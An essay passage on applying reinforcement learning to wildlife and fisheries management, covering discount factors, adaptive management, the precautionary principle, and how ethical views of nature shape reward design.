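RL engineers often choose a discount factor such as 0.95 because training tends to be more stable when the system does not look too far ahead. That justifies using the factor in training, but is a poor reason to evaluate the resulting policy with it. A fisheries agency could train with whatever factor works, then reject any policy that leaves too few fish after fifty simulated years, without discounting that outcome.

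### Learning by trial when harm is permanent

Ecologists were deliberately learning from their interventions long before anyone proposed using RL to do so. They call this *adaptive management*, a term from the 1970s. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated duck hunting this way since 1995. Each year it monitors the ducks, updates the weight it gives to each of several competing population models, and sets new hunting limits.

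Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) compare adaptive management with reinforcement learning in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*. In active adaptive management, managers choose some actions in order to learn from them, which is close to exploration in reinforcement learning. In passive adaptive management, they take whichever action currently looks best and learn from the result. Managers generally prefer the passive approach when the stakes are high.

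Wildlife management offers far fewer chances to learn than BCOOLER had. Duck-hunting rules are set once a year, so there have been about thirty decisions since 1995. BCOOLER made that many in two and a half hours. An RL system for wildlife would therefore have to do nearly all its exploring in a simulator, where each new run restores any population that went extinct in the last one. Its safety once deployed would then depend on how well the simulator represents extinction. The duck models already fit less well because they leave out climate change.

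The *precautionary principle* gives a reason to avoid experiments on the real stock. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection where damage could be serious or irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher similarly argued in 1974 that keeping an option open has a value of its own if people expect to know more later, and extinction closes the option permanently.

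The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. For example, a manager who waits for certainty before acting could lose an ecosystem that is near its tipping point. But Sunstein's objection is weaker when one action is plainly easier to undo than another. A fisheries agency can experiment by setting quotas below its best estimate, which risks a season's income instead of the fish stock. The agency will learn less about where collapse begins, and it should compensate the crews for the income they lose.

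The discount factor also affects this choice, so an agency that leaves it to its engineers lets them decide how much risk of extinction to accept. Suppose an experiment with higher quotas has a 1% chance of destroying the fishery, and the information gained is worth 10. If the fishery yields 30 a year, its future is worth 570 at a discount factor of 0.95, so the expected loss is 5.7 and the experiment looks worthwhile. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss rises to 29.7, which is more than the information is worth.

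Chapman and colleagues ask whether anyone is at fault when a policy learned by trial and error turns out badly. If there was a known risk of collapse, the agency that approved the experiment should be held responsible. They also worry that companies with enough computing power could take over algorithms that governments now maintain. If that happened, the agency would need the right to inspect the simulator and the reward, because otherwise it would be responsible for choices it had never seen.

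Better RL will not settle every conflict over the environment. On the Tallapoosa River in the southern United States, scientists spent nearly a decade studying how releases from a hydropower dam affected wildlife. Their model reduced the river to three possible states and four release patterns, and RL might have handled far more detail. But people still disagree about how to balance habitat with recreation, and a more detailed model would not resolve that disagreement.

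### Nature for its own sake

The simulated agent abandoned three ecosystems because rescuing each one would have cost more than the benefits it would provide. That could be the right decision on a *human-centred* view, since the money might do more good elsewhere, but on a *nature-centred* view an ecosystem's survival matters even if nobody benefits.

The philosopher Richard Routley defended the second view in 1973 with a thought experiment in which the last person on Earth spends their final days destroying every living thing they can reach. No human loses anything, but most people feel that this is wrong. A critic can reply that people feel this way because, in the real world, such destruction nearly always hurts someone. The philosopher Bryan Norton argued that the dispute matters less than it seems, because people who take a long and broad enough view of human interests will support much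 the same policies as people who value nature in itself. That is plausible for forests and fisheries that millions depend on, but less so for an obscure snail on land that someone wants to build on.

The two views also suggest different designs. Someone who values whales for tourism can put a price on each living whale and have the system weigh that against the value of the catch, but a high enough market price for the catch will always outweigh it. Someone who thinks the species has a claim to exist would set a minimum population that the system must preserve, whatever the market price.

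People who value nature in itself can still disagree about what to protect. Conservationists often save rare seabirds by killing the rats that eat their eggs. If an RL system planning such a campaign has a reward that counts species, the campaign registers only as a gain. If the reward counts the suffering of sentient beings, as the EU guidelines seem to invite, the suffering of thousands of poisoned rats counts against the campaign. UNESCO's concern for ecosystems supports the campaign, and a conservation agency would have to choose between the two approaches before it could write the reward.
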